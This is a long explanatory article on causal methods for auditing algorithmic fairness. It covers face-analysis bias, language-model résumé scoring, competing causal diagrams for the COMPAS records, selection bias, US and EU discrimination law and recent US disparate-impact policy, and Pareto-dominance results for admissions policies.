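Changing or randomising one input at a time produces some impossible people. Frye and colleagues point out that in the census data it can combine "never married" with "husband". The training data gives a model no basis for predictions about such a person, so its output may be arbitrary. This is the main argument for conditional values. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Aas, Jullum and Løland made this argument for risk management, where interventional values can be implausibly large for highly correlated features.

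It may also explain an odd result from Datta and colleagues. Randomising marital status narrowed the gap between the sexes by 9 points, while randomising the relationship feature, which contains much of the same information, widened it by 9.

Testing a classifier on impossible combinations of features can make a fair rule look unfair. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) describes software with separate yes-or-no inputs for "male" and "female". It gives a bonus to anyone who has met their goals and is either male or female. Everyone in the example is one or the other, so sex doesn't affect who gets the bonus. But if an auditor takes a man who has met his goals and changes "male" to "no" while leaving "female" at "no", the result is an impossible person who gets no bonus, and the software appears to discriminate.

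Features that go with the attribute can also leave an auditor without a valid comparison. Suppose only women may take three months of parental leave, and an employer gives bonuses only to men. No man can have taken the same leave, so an auditor cannot show the unfairness by changing only the sex of a woman who took it.

Cooper and Bousdira propose looking at the reasons for a decision instead. A reason is a minimal set of a person's features that guarantees the same decision for every possible person who shares them. They discard a reason if another one covers all the same people and more. A decision is unfair if every remaining reason includes a protected feature. The only remaining reason for the decision about the woman is that she is female, so the decision is unfair.

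The same approach can expose a rule that seems to use only legitimate features. In another of their examples, an adoption agency is allowed to consider whether a child is of the same race as each parent, but not whether the parents are of the same race as each other. It approves a couple if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other. Parents who both match the child must also match each other, so the agency approves all same-race couples and no others. Yet when the child matches both parents, the approval seems to depend only on the two permitted features.

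This method needs a complete list of the constraints. It also covers only strict impossibilities, but most features that go with a protected attribute, such as a short credit history, are simply more common in one group.

### Skin tone or hair length?

Photographs have no entry for race or sex that an auditor can change. In 2017, tests of three commercial systems that guess a person's sex from a photograph found far more errors for dark-skinned women than for other groups. The test photographs showed members of six national parliaments. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) noted that almost none of the light-skinned women in these photographs had short hair, so the systems might have been responding to skin tone, hair length or both.

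To separate the two, the researchers used an image generator to create 1,000 sets of eight faces. Each set covered every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, with other characteristics kept as constant as possible. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine, so the researchers adjusted the generator to vary each characteristic separately. The faces weren't of real people, so they used human annotators' judgements as the correct answers. They removed images that looked fake, ambiguous or too young, which left 5,335 of the 8,000.

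The researchers also tested two classifiers of their own, each trained on a different public collection of faces. On the parliamentary photographs, both made the most errors on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the synthetic faces, changing skin tone made no consistent difference to the errors. The classifiers made more errors on women with short hair than on women with longer hair, while hair length hardly mattered for men. A regression that adjusted for the other characteristics also pointed to effects of age and facial hair.

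This suggests that adding women with short hair to the training data could help, while adding dark-skinned women might do little if most of them had long hair. Even if hair length explains the errors, the classifiers will still make more errors on dark-skinned women in any population where these women more often have short hair. Critics who see hairstyle as part of what race means socially would also object to treating the two as separate causes.

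Some confounding may remain. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that earrings may have mattered, but had not asked annotators to record them. Beards and make-up were each still much more common on one sex, and the generator had learned mostly from white faces. The experiment did not test the commercial systems, so it cannot show that hair length explains their errors.

### Names, qualifications and photographs on résumés

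*PopResume* applies pathway analysis to language models that score résumés. Its 60,884 artificial résumés cover nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. The researchers drew age, sex, race, state and education from a US census survey and estimated work experience from a second survey, so that these characteristics would correlate as they do among real workers. They then used simple rules to turn each profile into a résumé. Models released between 2023 and 2025 scored each résumé from 0 to 100 for a given job.

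The analysis treats education and experience as legitimate routes from sex or race to the score, and names and home state as proxies. The direct effect is whatever remains after accounting for both. The table shows four results for sex, in points, where positive numbers favour men.

| Model and occupation | Total | Direct | Name and state | Education and experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, accountants | 1.2 | 2.2 | −2.6 | 1.6 |
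| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants | 1.1 | 5.3 | −6.2 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, software developers | 1.2 | −0.1 | −1.5 | 2.8 |
| Mistral 7B, construction labourers | 0.2 | −2.4 | 2.4 | 0.2 |

The first three totals are almost equal but have different sources. The fourth is too small to distinguish from zero, but it combines two larger effects that cancel out. Of the 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and protected attribute, 53 had significant effects through both qualifications and proxies.

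The direct effects are harder to interpret. The résumés without photographs never state sex or race, but the analysis found a significant direct effect in 49 of 80 cases. *PopResume* takes this as evidence that the models infer the attribute from clues such as names and then use it. But a model that infers sex from a name is responding to the name, so that influence belongs to the proxy route. Sex can affect the text of these résumés only through name, state, education and experience, so no direct effect could remain if the analysis held all four exactly fixed.

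The most likely explanation is that the analysis did not hold these features exactly fixed. To get stable estimates, the researchers sorted first names into male, female and neutral groups by how often each sex uses them. They also grouped states into four regions and education into three levels. If a model responds to differences between names within a group, the analysis can count that response as a direct effect.

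Limited overlap is also a problem. Few men have names from the female group, so it is hard to separate the effect of sex from the effect of a name. This may be why the two effects are often large and opposite. Their sum is probably a better guide. For Gemini and accountants, it is about −1 point, which means something other than qualifications slightly favours women. The researchers have not yet tested their method on a model with a known bias, which would help to settle the matter.

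In many audits, researchers put different names on the same application, but a first name that suggests an applicant's race may also suggest their parents' social class. A lower score could be a response to either. *PopResume* avoids this by drawing first names according to sex and age only, and surnames according to race only. This makes the names less realistic, because real first names carry information about race, so the results for race may understate how much names matter.

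Photographs make a direct effect possible because a face can show sex and race in ways that the recorded mediators do not cover. The researchers generated a portrait for each applicant and compared the scores with and without it. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of 20 comparisons. The largest change was in InternVL2-8B's scores for construction labourers, where the direct advantage for men rose from 0.1 to 7.4 points. GPT-4o gave White applicants direct penalties of 0.4 to 0.9 points in four of the five occupations, but only with photographs.

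These comparisons show that the models respond to something in the portraits, but not necessarily to sex or race alone. The researchers specified only age, race, sex, formal clothes and a plain background, and acknowledge that hairstyles and glasses may also have varied. If the image generator gave men and women different hairstyles, part of the 7.4 points could be a response to hair. To find out, they would have to vary hair and sex separately, as Balakrishnan and colleagues did.

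## How the choice of diagram changes the verdict

Researchers may draw different diagrams for the same data, and the split into direct, indirect and spurious effects can change with the diagram. For example, several teams have analysed the same public records from COMPAS, the Florida risk software, and reached different conclusions about race.

### The Broward County records

COMPAS computes its scores from 137 questionnaire variables, using a secret formula. The software converts the raw score, which can take any value, to a whole number from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores of Broward County defendants, along with their race, sex, age, prior offences and current charge, and whether they reoffended within two years. These records lack most of the questionnaire answers.

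ProPublica made two arguments that the software was biased. The better-known one, which led to the dispute over calibration, is that the software's errors differed by race. According to Rho and colleagues' summary, among people who did not reoffend, the software overstated the risk of 45% of black defendants and 23% of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it understated the risk of 48% of white defendants and 28% of black ones.

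The other argument relied on a regression that predicted scores from race, age, sex and criminal history. Being black was still associated with a higher score after adjusting for the other three variables. This is a claim about a direct effect, so it depends on which variables cause which.

### Age and sex as confounders

Plečko and Bareinboim treat age and sex as confounders of race. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) uses the same arrangement, with juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge as mediators. It compares the outcome rate among White defendants with the rate all defendants would have if they were White. The rate among White defendants is 2.6 percentage points lower. Age accounts for 2.2 of those points and sex for 0.4.

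This result holds only if race does not influence age. Race doesn't change anyone's date of birth, but the records give people's age when they were assessed after an arrest. If police tend to arrest black people at younger ages, the recorded age is partly a consequence of race, and some or all of the 2.2 points belong to the indirect effect.

### A curve that can look like an effect of race

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, object that ProPublica's regression adjusted for age by assuming that each extra year lowers the score by the same amount. The software's documentation describes a formula of this kind, a weighted sum of age, age at first arrest and several subscales, including history of violence.

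If the documentation were right, the lowest scores at each age should lie on a straight line, because the people with those scores have no criminal record to raise them. Rudin and colleagues instead estimate that each additional year of age lowers the general score by 0.056 points up to age 33, by 0.032 from 33 to 50, and by 0.021 after that.

The bend matters because black defendants in the data are younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants. Suppose a score depends only on age and is 8 at age 20, 5 at age 30 and 2 at age 60. Half the black defendants are 20 and half are 30, while half the white defendants are 30 and half are 60. If the groups are equally large, a regression on race and a straight-line age term attributes 0.6 extra points to being black, even though 30-year-olds of both races score 5. With other age distributions, the false effect could be zero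 or negative, so the bend casts doubt on ProPublica's regression without proving that race has no effect.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted their age curve from the scores and tried to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. Race hardly improved the predictions, so they concluded that the score depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

This evidence is less reassuring than it seems. Adding race to boosted decision trees reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. If race divides defendants into two groups and shifts the score by a constant amount, the shift must be at least 0.24 points to produce that improvement. That is about the effect of being four years younger for someone under 33. The shift could reflect the questionnaire's items on work, education and drug use, which are not in the public data.

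Rudin and colleagues also show that age alone can produce the pattern of errors in ProPublica's first argument. They tested a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. Its false alarm rate was about 10 points higher for black defendants, and its rate of missed reoffenders was about 10 points higher for white defendants. The gaps for COMPAS were larger.

### A diagram learned from the data

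Rho and colleagues used an algorithm to propose the diagram. They first reduced every variable to two values, such as age under or over 30, two or fewer prior offences or more than two, and a score of up to 5 or above 5. They then used Fast Causal Inference (FCI), which tests which variables remain associated when others are held fixed. FCI allows for hidden common causes and returns a family of diagrams that fit the test results equally well.

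The researchers then ruled out arrows between race, sex and age, arrows from the offence record to any of these, and arrows from the current charge to earlier offences. They allowed hidden common causes wherever the remaining possibilities included them. This left one diagram for each protected attribute.

The last step is to sample causal models, as described earlier. A hidden cause could take any number of values, but Rho and colleagues prove that a limited number is enough to reproduce both the data and the fairness measure. For four yes-or-no variables, 17 values are enough. In each round, the algorithm assigns every defendant a value of the hidden causes, fits rules that reproduce the defendant's record, and updates the estimated frequency of each hidden value. The researchers discarded the first 2,000 rounds and computed the fairness measures in each of the next 4,000. The middle 95%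 of the results form the interval.

African-American defendants were 25.4 percentage points more likely than others to score above 5. The interval for the spurious effect was 23.5 to 27.7 points, and the direct and indirect effects were both exactly zero.

Those zeros come from the chosen diagram, which has no directed path from race to the score, so the effects of race have to be zero whatever the scores are. The spurious effect then equals the whole gap by definition, and its interval only shows the uncertainty in estimating that gap. The 25 points are a difference between two groups of people. Rho and colleagues describe the result as the change in a person's chance of a high score if that person had been African-American, but in their diagram, changing someone's race would not change that chance.

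They still consider the gap unfair because software can disadvantage black defendants by using or inferring something like their postal code, even when race has no causal effect in the diagram.

The diagram also has no direct arrow for sex. Men were 6.3 points more likely to score above 5, but the intervals for the indirect and spurious effects both included zero.

### Three intervals for one effect of age

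The diagram for age includes a direct arrow to the score. Rho and colleagues report three intervals for this effect. The intervals seem to conflict because they measure different things.

| Change in how age affects the score directly | People | Interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| From over 30 to under 30 | Those over 30 | 3.3 to 45.1 |
| From under 30 to over 30 | Not stated | −23.5 to 0.1 |
| Direction not stated | Everyone | −0.4 to 9.8 |

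The first interval comes from the paper's table of results and the second from the accompanying text. They have opposite signs because they describe opposite changes, and both suggest that youth raises the score. The third interval is for a path-specific effect averaged over the whole population. If that effect runs from young to old, as the paper's notation suggests, it implies that youth lowers the score. Because the intervals are so wide and the groups differ so much, the safest conclusion is that people over 30 would probably score higher if the software treated them as younger.

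Splitting age at 30 also brings back the problem that Rudin and colleagues identified. They estimate that the general score falls by about 0.6 points between the ages of 18 and 29. Controlling only for whether someone is under 30 does not account for age differences within that group, which may then look like a link between race and the score.

### Race as a starting point

Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, place race, sex and age at the start of the diagram, with arrows to prior offences, the charge and the outcome. Their outcome is whether a defendant reoffended within two years, not the COMPAS score.

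Their method, causal ANOVA, simulates defendants from the fitted diagram. It then redraws one attribute, such as race, and recalculates everything downstream while keeping the other random influences fixed. The "explainability" score is the variance of the resulting changes in the outcome, divided by twice the variance of the outcome. A score of 0 means redrawing the attribute changes nothing, and 1 means it changes the outcome as much as simulating an entirely new person would. Overall, age scores 0.128, race 0.050 and sex 0.034, though the scores for sex and race vary with age.

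| Attribute | Under 25 | 25 to 45 | Over 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.103 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| Race | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.100 |

Xiong and Gao conclude that race becomes more important with age. Their own regression gives this little support, since it shows no significant difference between the effect of race on people over 45 and its effect on those aged 25 to 45. The scores also have no sign, so they don't show which group reoffends more. Because the method draws race and age independently, it leaves out the six-year difference in median age that matters so much to Rudin and colleagues.

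*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that COMPAS is biased, based on three methods that estimate the average causal effect of race. In Rho and colleagues' diagram, that effect is exactly zero. The table compares the four studies that give more detail.

| Study | Outcome | Assumed role of race | Result for race |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* | "High risk" of reoffending within two years | Shares a source with age and sex; can affect the offence record | Spurious effect of 2.6 points, mostly from age |
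| Rudin and colleagues | Raw score, minus the age curve | Associated with age and criminal history | Weak dependence at most |
| Rho and colleagues | Score above 5 | Linked to the score only by hidden common causes | The whole 25.4-point gap is spurious |
| Xiong and Gao | Reoffending within two years | Has no causes; affects the record and the outcome | Explainability of 0.050 |

The sizes of these results are not comparable because the studies use different outcomes and compare different groups. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* compares White defendants with everyone else, while Rho and colleagues compare African-American defendants with everyone else.

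### Why the records cannot choose

The disagreement about race would remain if every study used the same outcome. Suppose 60% of black defendants and 40% of white ones have several prior offences. Software gives a high score to 70% of people with several priors and 20% of the rest, whatever their race. It then gives a high score to 50% of black defendants and 40% of white ones. Two diagrams fit these figures perfectly:

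race → priors → score

race ← hidden cause → priors → score

In the first diagram, race affects priors, perhaps because police watch black people more closely, so the 10-point gap is an indirect effect. In the second, a hidden cause links race and priors, perhaps the neighbourhood a family has lived in for generations, so the gap is a spurious effect. In both diagrams, race and score are unrelated among people with the same priors. An algorithm like FCI can detect only this pattern, so it can't tell the diagrams apart. Knowing that race comes before priors doesn't help, because the hidden cause could come before both.

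As in lending, the role of age here depends on which attribute is being studied. Age is a confounder in a study of race, but race and sex are confounders in a study of age.

Race is associated with age and sex in the COMPAS data, with no recorded cause. Plečko and Bareinboim found similar unexplained associations between sex and both age and race in the Adult income data. They represent each association with a two-headed arrow, which stands for an unrecorded common source. The arrow lets the analyst avoid giving a historical explanation, such as how China's one-child policy changed the ratio of boys to girls in cities. But it also requires the analyst to call the resulting part of the gap spurious.

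### Who gets into the data

Sex is close to random at birth, so it should have little association with race in the general population. An association between them in a data set may come from how people entered it. Everyone in the COMPAS data had been arrested, and both race and behaviour can affect arrests.

Suppose 100 black and 100 white people commit serious offences, and another 100 of each commit minor ones. Police arrest all the serious offenders, but only 50 of the black minor offenders and 10 of the white ones. Serious charges then make up 67% of black arrests and 91% of white ones. Software that considered only the charge would give black defendants lower scores on average, and an analyst might report an indirect effect in their favour. But the charges differ only because the police arrested black people for minor offences that they mostly ignored in white people.

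*Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* shows when selection undermines the usual models. These models assume that the attribute has no causes and that the unrecorded influences on the variables are independent. Together, these assumptions imply "ignorability", which means that if the men in the data had been women, they would on average have looked like the women in the data.

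A randomised trial ensures a condition similar to ignorability by assigning treatments at random. Among law-school applicants, ignorability implies that every man who applied would also have gone to college, taken the entrance test and applied if he had been born a woman. That is hard to believe if society discourages some women from a career in law.

Even if ignorability holds for birth sex in the whole population, it survives selection only under one of three conditions:

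- the data cover everyone, as in a census;
- selection does not depend on both sex and the features, as in a random sample;
- selection depends on them, but its effects happen to cancel exactly.

The Adult data fail a test of ignorability. They include everyone in a set of census records who worked at least some hours and earned more than $100, so a woman who meets these conditions is certain to be included. But women overall are 0.475 times as likely as men to be included. If ignorability held, the same woman would have had a 1 ÷ 0.475 = 210% chance of inclusion as a man, which is impossible. A data set that passes this test may still violate ignorability.

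The paper concludes that the Adult experiments of Chiappa and of Nabi and Shpitser do not meet the conditions for computing path-specific effects. The objection also applies to the 17.5-point effect through marital status that Zhang, Wu and Wu found in the same data, because that estimate relies on similar assumptions.

The argument leaves out race, because ignorability is implausible for race even without selection. A child's race at birth is associated with the parents' education, wealth and neighbourhood. Adding the parents' race to the diagram does not solve this, because the parents' race is associated with the grandparents' circumstances in the same way.

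### Letting an algorithm sort the variables

Causal discovery algorithms can also change how an analysis divides a gap. In *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026) studied 299 patients with heart failure, with gender as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. One expert helped draw a reference diagram, which they compared with the results of four algorithms.

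| Algorithm | Links found, out of 27 in the expert's diagram | Extra links |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 |
| FCI | 7 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 3 |

The researchers then calculated the effects of gender under the expert's diagram and under FCI's. The other variables were mediators in the expert's diagram, but only ejection fraction, a measure of how well the heart pumps, was a mediator in FCI's. The contributions of the rest moved from the indirect effect to the spurious one. Nagesh and colleagues compared the other three algorithms only on the links they found, so the study does not show whether the effects would have been divided differently under those algorithms' diagrams.

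The direct effect changed from −6.9 to +3.2 points and the indirect effect from −4.5 to +5.0. These reversals mean little, because the standard deviations of both estimates exceeded 39 points under the expert's diagram. The change of roles is more informative. With only 299 patients, an algorithm can easily leave out an arrow just because it missed a weak association. The expert's diagram isn't a reliable standard either, because it reflects one person's judgement and contains loops, which the usual methods do not allow.

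### Letting software write the report

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* presents FairMind, a tool that automates the analysis using the standard fairness model. The user names the protected attribute, the outcome, the confounders and the mediators. FairMind estimates the probabilities, computes the effects and passes the figures to a language model, which writes a report. In a test using data on 395 students, a language model that received the raw data instead of FairMind's figures miscalculated the total effect and misdescribed the mediator's role.

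But the user still chooses each variable's role in the diagram. Two of the paper's examples are about why women in the Adult data are more likely than men to have low incomes.

| | First example | Second example |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | Education | Relationship, native country |
| Mediators | Working hours | Working hours, occupation |
| Gap | About 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect | About 16 points | −0.5 points |
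| Spurious effect | Not the main part | 16.8 points |

The paper attributes most of the first gap to the direct effect of gender. It finds "no substantial discrimination" in the second because it classes 97% of that gap as spurious. Nearly all of the spurious part comes from "relationship", a variable that records, among other things, whether someone is a husband or a wife. In this template, the attribute must not influence a confounder, but sex largely determines whether a married person is a husband or a wife. Plečko and Bareinboim treated marital and family status as mediators when they analysed pay in 2018 US census data. Zhang, Wu and Wu also treated them as mediators, and their estimate of 17.5 points of indirect discrimination is almost the same size as the effect that FairMind classes as spurious.

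The second example also lacks overlap, because the data contain few or no women who are husbands or men who are wives. FairMind adds one imaginary case to each combination, so it still returns a figure. These added cases may explain why the overall gap differs between the examples, since a simple comparison of men and women in the same data shouldn't depend on the diagram.

The language model is unlikely to catch such a mistake because it receives only the computed results and is instructed to use nothing else. The paper suggests adding algorithms that automatically distinguish mediators from confounders, but the example with race and priors shows that data may not be enough to tell them apart.

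### Evidence that could decide between diagrams

Knowing how a variable came about can rule out some diagrams. "Husband" cannot be a confounder of sex, for instance, whatever the data look like. Some diagrams also have testable implications. If race affects a score only through priors, there should be no racial gap in scores among people with the same priors. A gap would show that the diagram lacks an arrow or a common cause, or that the analyst has measured something too coarsely, as with age.

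Researchers need information from outside the records to tell an indirect effect from a spurious one. They could measure the suspected common cause, such as the neighbourhood where defendants grew up, and see whether the link between race and priors disappears among people from the same neighbourhood. They could also compare traffic stops by day and by night, as in the study mentioned earlier. Smaller racial disparities after dark would support an arrow from race to the police record. Data on people the police never arrested would help with selection bias.

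Access to the software would settle some of the dispute over COMPAS. An auditor could vary age one year at a time to see how the score changes, and change the answers about work and education to measure their effect. But the auditor would still not learn why black and white defendants give different answers.

Without such evidence, an analyst can report results for every plausible diagram. Rho and colleagues' algorithm can do this, but for COMPAS they used only one diagram per attribute. In the example with priors, an analyst who kept both diagrams would have to report that the indirect effect could be either zero or the full 10 points.

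## Which pathways to block, and what blocking costs

People who accept the same causal diagram can still disagree about which of its pathways are unfair. For the COMPAS data, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, imagine a court that lets predictions differ by race because of age and sex, but not because of offence records. With the same diagram, Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, imagine a team that keeps the pathway through offence records and removes the one through age and sex. The choice between them depends on a legal or moral judgement that isn't in the diagram. Whoever makes that judgement may also want to know how much each choice would reduce accuracy.

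### Legal doctrines and causal routes

In US employment law, disparate treatment roughly corresponds to direct effects, and disparate impact covers neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group. The National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) describes how a disparate-impact claim works under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination. A worker first traces a disparity to a particular policy. The employer must then show that the policy is job-related and consistent with business necessity, for example because it predicts who will perform well. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying another policy that would meet the employer's needs with less harm.

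Plečko and Bareinboim match disparate impact to indirect effects, but the doctrine also covers spurious ones, because it applies to an employer's practices rather than to the separate routes that a causal diagram traces from the attribute. At the firm with the 26-point gap, dropping the penalty for older applicants would narrow the gap by 4 points, so a woman could challenge the penalty without explaining why the female applicants were older.

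European Union law has a similar pair of doctrines. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of the attribute. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a group at a particular disadvantage.

| Doctrine | Closest causal effect | Main defence |
|---|---|---|
| US disparate treatment | Direct | Genuine job requirements, but never for race |
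| US disparate impact | Indirect and spurious | Business necessity |
| EU direct discrimination | Direct | Only the exceptions in the legislation, which are broader for age |
| EU indirect discrimination | Indirect and spurious | An appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim |

### Where the match fails

Disparate treatment requires intent, which does not appear in the diagram. Suppose a manager wants to hire fewer women, knows that women have more career gaps, and has the hiring software penalise gaps for that reason. The software never reads sex, so the direct effect of sex is zero. A court could still find disparate treatment, because the manager chose the rule to exclude women. A direct effect can also arise without that motive, as with the neural network that used applicants' sex to make up for missing recommendations.

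Under UK and EU law, a rule that never mentions a protected attribute such as sex can still discriminate directly if it relies on a feature inseparable from that attribute. Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argued in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to classify biased software as indirect discrimination.

The best-known British example is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people of state pension age swim free, which at the time meant women from 60 and men from 65. Mr James and his wife were both 61, and only he had to pay. The House of Lords found direct sex discrimination, although the council had wanted to help pensioners. A causal analyst would draw sex → pension status → fee and report an indirect effect, since the council charged men and women with the same pension status the same fee. The distinction matters because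 the council could have tried to justify indirect discrimination, but not direct discrimination.

It is less clear how this applies to software that infers sex from hundreds of weak clues. British courts have generally looked for an exact correspondence between the criterion and the attribute. A model that predicts sex correctly 95% of the time does not meet that standard, even if its decisions are almost the same as those of a model that uses the sex stated on the form.

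### US policy since April 2025

The US government has turned against disparate-impact liability. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) traces the doctrine, which Congress later wrote into law, to the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In Executive Order 14281 of April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. According to the Justice Department, he objected in the order that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the order led the department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to drop the doctrine.

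On June 9, 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further and told the EEOC that the agency's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional because they pressed employers to base decisions on race. The Office of Legal Counsel (2026) called for three changes.

- An employer only has to show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
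- Workers must show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and not "external factors" or the employer's other practices.
- Workers must identify an available alternative that serves the employer equally well and causes less disparity.

The DOJ opinion, as extracted in Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026), presumes that certain practices are job-related, including aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements. The employer in *Griggs* lost over these two kinds of requirement because it had not shown that they were related to job performance.

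On June 30, the EEOC rescinded two nearly 40-year-old documents, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). The law has not changed. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says the opinion binds only the EEOC, and National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that workers can still bring private and state-law claims.

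The new position makes direct effects more important. SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* explains that, under the opinion, a statistical disparity matters only if it helps reveal intentional discrimination. Of the 26-point gap at the firm, the 10 direct points are strong evidence that the firm takes sex into account. The other 16 could arise without anyone at a firm considering sex, and a penalty on career gaps can easily meet the "rational, convenient, or helpful" standard.

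The rule about external factors could exclude even more. On one reading, the penalty for career gaps causes 12 points of disparity, because removing the penalty would shrink the disparity by that much. On another, women's more frequent career gaps are themselves an external factor, so the firm has caused none of those 12 points. A court that took the second view would have little left to examine except the direct effect.

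### *Mobley v. Workday*

The choice of doctrine affected which claims could proceed in a California lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that employers use to screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the company's platform without success. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. In July 2024, a federal judge let his disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant its tools to discriminate. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

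The surviving claims are therefore the kind the government now wants to restrict. The new opinion does not end them, because Mobley is a private plaintiff. The opinion also concerns only Title VII, while his age claim falls under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which lets an employer rely on any "reasonable factor other than age". That defense is already easier to prove than business necessity.

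A disparate-impact claim could rest on any screening rule that disadvantages older applicants, such as one that uses years of experience or the date of a degree. A plaintiff trying to revive a claim of intentional discrimination would benefit far more from showing that changing only the age on an application changes the recommendation. If the software receives a graduation year but no age, that test will always show no effect, and the dispute becomes whether graduation year can be separated from age.

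### Policies that everyone would trade away

Blocking a pathway can also harm the people it is meant to help. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) studies five fairness conditions, using college admissions as its example. Let D be the decision, A the applicant's race and X everything the college knows about the applicant, including race. Y(1) is whether the applicant would graduate from any college if admitted to this one, Y(0) is whether they would if rejected, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

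- Counterfactual predictive parity, Y(1) ⊥ A | D = 0: among rejected applicants, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same in each group.
- Counterfactual equalized odds, D ⊥ A | Y(1): the groups have equal admission rates among those who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not.
- Conditional principal fairness, D ⊥ A | Y(0), Y(1), S: the groups have equal admission rates among applicants who share both potential outcomes and some chosen features S.
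- Counterfactual fairness, E[D(a′) | X] = E[D | X]: changing an applicant's race, and everything that follows from it, leaves the chance of admission the same.
- Path-specific fairness: the same requirement, but with race changed only along chosen pathways.

The stakeholders all want graduates, and some also want more students from an underrepresented group. Each values admitting an applicant at

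u(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | X = x) + λ · [1 if in the group, otherwise 0],

where λ is zero or more and differs between stakeholders. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if another policy with no more places is better for every one of them.

For example, suppose 800 majority and 200 minority applicants compete for 250 places. Half of the majority and 30% of the minority are well prepared and have a 90% chance of graduating. Everyone else has a 50% chance.

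| Policy | Minority students admitted | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery among all applicants | 50 | 171 |
| Lottery among the well prepared | 33 | 225 |
| All 60 well-prepared minority applicants, then 190 from the majority | 60 | 225 |

The first policy admits fewer minority students and produces fewer graduates than the last, so every stakeholder prefers the last. Someone who cares enough about diversity might still prefer the first policy to the second.

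Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants. In the simulation, race influences educational opportunities, which influence both preparation and test scores, and the college sees only race and the test score. They computed the best policy that satisfied each of the five conditions, with λ = ¼. In every case, another policy would have admitted more minority students and produced more graduates.

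Counterfactual fairness did especially badly because it required the college to admit applicants by lottery. Path-specific fairness also required a lottery when it blocked the route race → opportunities → test score → decision. Under either rule, the applicant with the highest chance of admission must have the same chance as the average of the people they might have been in the other group. If their counterpart could have had any score, that average can equal the maximum only if everyone in the other group has the maximum chance. By the same reasoning, so must everyone in the first group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race did not influence age, it could admit people by age but still not by test score.

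The general theorem covers every condition on the list except counterfactual predictive parity. For "almost every" distribution of applicants, any policy that satisfies one of these conditions is strongly dominated. The exceptions depend on coincidences that a slight change in the applicants would remove. The argument is easiest to follow for counterfactual equalized odds. An undominated policy has to admit the most promising applicants in each group, so it needs a cutoff for each group. The number of places and the requirement of equal admission rates among future graduates determine both cutoffs. The condition also requires equal admission rates among future non-graduates, which those cutoffs would produce only by luck.

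### What the theorem does not cover

Some undominated policies satisfy counterfactual predictive parity. Nilforoshan and colleagues rule them out only in certain cases, such as when graduation chances follow a particular family of bell-like curves and are lower on average in the minority group. The lottery result also has exceptions. If belonging to one group lowered everyone's test score by exactly 50 points, setting the groups' cutoffs 50 points apart would satisfy the path-specific condition. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such a uniform effect unlikely.

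The theorem also assumes that stakeholders agree on how to rank applicants within each group and on which applicants are worth admitting. They may differ only in how much weight they give to group membership. The theorem does not apply to someone who thinks using race is wrong whatever the results, and such a person could reasonably refuse the trade.

Undominated policies generally need a separate cutoff for each race, but in 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. In the theorem, a policy is "feasible" if it admits no more students than there are places, whether or not it is legal. The college may therefore be legally barred from adopting the policy that every stakeholder prefers.

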